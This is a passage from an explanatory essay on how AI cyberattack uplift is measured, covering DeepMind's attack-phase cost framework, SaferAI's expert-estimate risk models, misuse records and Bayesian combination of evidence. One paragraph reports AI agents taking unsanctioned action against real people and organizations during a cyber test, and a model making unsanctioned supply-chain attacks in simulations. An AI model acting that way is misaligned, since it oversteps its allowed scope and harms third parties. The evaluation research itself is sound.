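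Even randomized trials have trouble keeping the control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. Both would make a new model's uplift look smaller. This is a problem for Google DeepMind, whose baseline is a world without generative AI, because a control group with ordinary internet access no longer matches that baseline.

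### The expensive steps in an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have tried to connect test results to real attacks by asking which steps require the most resources from attackers. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's data on other incidents, and from these chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and attacks using zero-days.

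Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase of 13 famous attacks without AI, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The experts also estimated what equipment each phase would require. The researchers converted the days into money and called any phase that accounted for at least 10 percent of the total cost a bottleneck. Finally, they tested a model on 50 unpublished challenges involving the skills needed at the bottlenecks.

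The cost shares set a limit on how much cheaper a model can make an attack. The last column below is a calculation from their averages:

| Phase | Average share of cost | Cost left if this phase and all those above it became free |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack tools | 36% | 64% |
| Gathering information | 19% | 45% |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as theft or sabotage | 18% | 27% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 10% | 17% |
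| Delivering the attack | 8% | 9% |
| Controlling the captured machines | 6% | 3% |
| Installing the attacker's software | 3% | about 0% |

A model that eliminated the cost of the two most expensive phases would make the average attack only about 2.2 times cheaper. To reach the tenfold saving in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy, it would have to eliminate the cost of the five most expensive phases or cut the cost of every phase by 90%, so a high score on exploit-writing alone would not be enough.

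Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40 percent of the tasks about avoiding detection and 6 percent of those about exploiting flaws. They concluded that the model could not give attackers a breakthrough. The model is now very old, so this result is more outdated than the method.

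The method's main weakness is its choice of attacker. A Google expert can already do every phase, so a model only saves that person time. Someone who can't write an exploit wouldn't succeed even with unlimited time. A model that makes this possible could turn a harmless person into a dangerous one, even if it saves the expert only a tenth of the time. The 13 attacks are also historical, and an attacker with a capable agent might choose a quite different plan that avoids the steps that took longest in 2015.

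### Multiplying expert estimates

Making an attack easier adds to expected harm only if somebody carries it out. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate expected harm for the research organization SaferAI in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

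They first estimated these numbers assuming that AI gives attackers negligible help. Then they estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, another public set of hacking tasks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that experts have to supply the estimates because the links between capability and risk are too complex to map directly.

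Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to help with one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made estimates alone, discussed them with the others, and then revised them. Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts for the other scenarios. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected annual loss.

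Murray and colleagues found that human and simulated experts' estimates of added risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The two groups' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6 percentage points on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. If all three were 70 percent lower, their product would be 37 times smaller.

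A gap that large makes a dollar threshold nearly useless on its own. If one group expects a model to add $5 billion in losses and another expects $400 million, a regulator with a $1 billion threshold can pick the estimate that supports the conclusion it prefers. Agreement among the human experts wouldn't show that their estimate was right either, because nobody knows the true number of attackers. Criminals don't publish how many attacks they attempt, and victims often hide the ones that succeed.

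In the scenarios for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, giving attackers AI reduced the expected loss, which is probably an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to the simulated experts' belief that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the rare but very expensive outcomes. A regulator who saw only the total might think the models had made large companies safer.

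The benchmarks also limit how high the risk estimates can go. The highest level in these risk models is an AI that can do every task in the two benchmarks. Mythos Preview could already do practically every task in Cybench, so the parts of the estimates that depend on Cybench can't rise any further for a better model.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their work is more useful for locating disagreements. If two experts differ about how dangerous an AI model is, they can find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the size of the losses, and perhaps look for evidence on that point. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which builds a similar risk model for self-spreading attacks like WannaCry, notes that few risk models for AI and hacking have been published.

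### Records of misuse

Records of real attacks avoid the artificiality of tests, but they are incomplete. The 12,000 cases that Rodriguez and colleagues used are attempts to use AI, such as asking about published flaws or improving fraudulent emails. They show what attackers wanted, but not whether the help made an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

Anthropic described banning a user with limited coding ability who was using Claude to develop malware. Novice thresholds are meant to cover such users. But counting this case as uplift would require knowing whether the malware worked and whether the user would otherwise have bought malware from another criminal.

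A company also sees only its own users. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it tested matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Criminals who run such a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer, so recorded misuse might fall only because criminals have switched to open-weight models. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database linking AI misuse to actual attacks. This would help, but it would still miss these users.

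For unsupervised agents, incidents are better evidence than any uplift trial, because the danger is what a model does without a criminal asking. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's own test had found no attacks by Astra on the surrounding security systems. The two tests covered different behaviour, so both results can be right, but a developer that ran only one would be misled.

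### Combining the evidence

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that a single test is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would. In practice, people at the company developing the model review all the evidence and make a judgment.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposes making that judgment explicit with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked probabilities that evaluators update as evidence arrives. Suppose they initially think there is a 20 percent chance that a model can take over a typical company network. It then succeeds on a simulated network without defenders. If 80 percent of capable models would pass this test, but so would 20 percent of incapable ones, the chance rises to 50 percent:

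(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The model then fails a test against active defenders. If 30 percent of capable models and 90 percent of incapable ones would fail that test, the chance that the model is capable falls to 25 percent.

These numbers are invented, and real ones would come from experts who might disagree as widely as those in the SaferAI study. But an outsider could see which number most affected the conclusion and challenge it, which they couldn't do with a list of test results followed by the words "holistic judgment".

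The calculation still doesn't determine what to do about a 25 percent chance. OpenAI acted on Astra when it "could not rule out" a Critical capability, but that phrase doesn't specify whether a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance would count as ruled out. The right cutoff depends on how bad it would be to restrict a safe model compared with releasing a dangerous one.

### What defenders gain

Most of these methods measure only what attackers gain. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that their challenges don't measure how much the same agents help defenders. Murray and colleagues estimate how much more often attacks would succeed if defenses didn't improve, although defenders can buy the same models.

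Testers in the trial by Yu and colleagues found nearly three times as many problems, which would help a hospital that hired them but would also help a gang attacking the hospital. The trial measures the skill both sides need, but not which side benefits more, which depends on whether the hospital fixes the problems before a gang finds them.

BountyBench could help compare how much a model helps attackers and defenders. It tests whether a model can find, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities. A model that patches far more flaws than it exploits looks better for defenders than one that does the reverse, even if their overall scores are the same. Murray and colleagues used the benchmark only to estimate the danger from attackers.

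*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measures defense more directly, but it compares AI defenders with no active defenders. Most large companies already employ people to watch their networks, so some of the fall in attackers' success might have happened with human defenders too. To isolate what the model adds, researchers would need to run the same attacks against a human team with and without the model. The paper also reports that a network's monitoring tools were critical to the outcome, so a company that records little of what happens on its machines would probably gain less from an AI defender.

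The UK government has tried models on its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using models to look for mistakes in the setup of the institute's cloud platform. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is a similar case study of cyber defense across government. Exercises like these show whether a model works on real, untidy systems, which tests on a laboratory network may not show. Calculating how many break-ins they prevent would require estimates of how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, and the uncertainty of those same estimates makes expected harm hard to calculate.

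For the patching program, the most useful measurement would compare how long a model takes to turn a published fix into a working exploit with how long customers take to install the fix. If the exploit takes a day and half the customers update within a week, the model endangers most of them for several days, even if it also helped the vendor find many flaws. Evaluators can measure the exploit time in a laboratory, and installation times can come from software vendors, many of whom can already see which versions their customers run.
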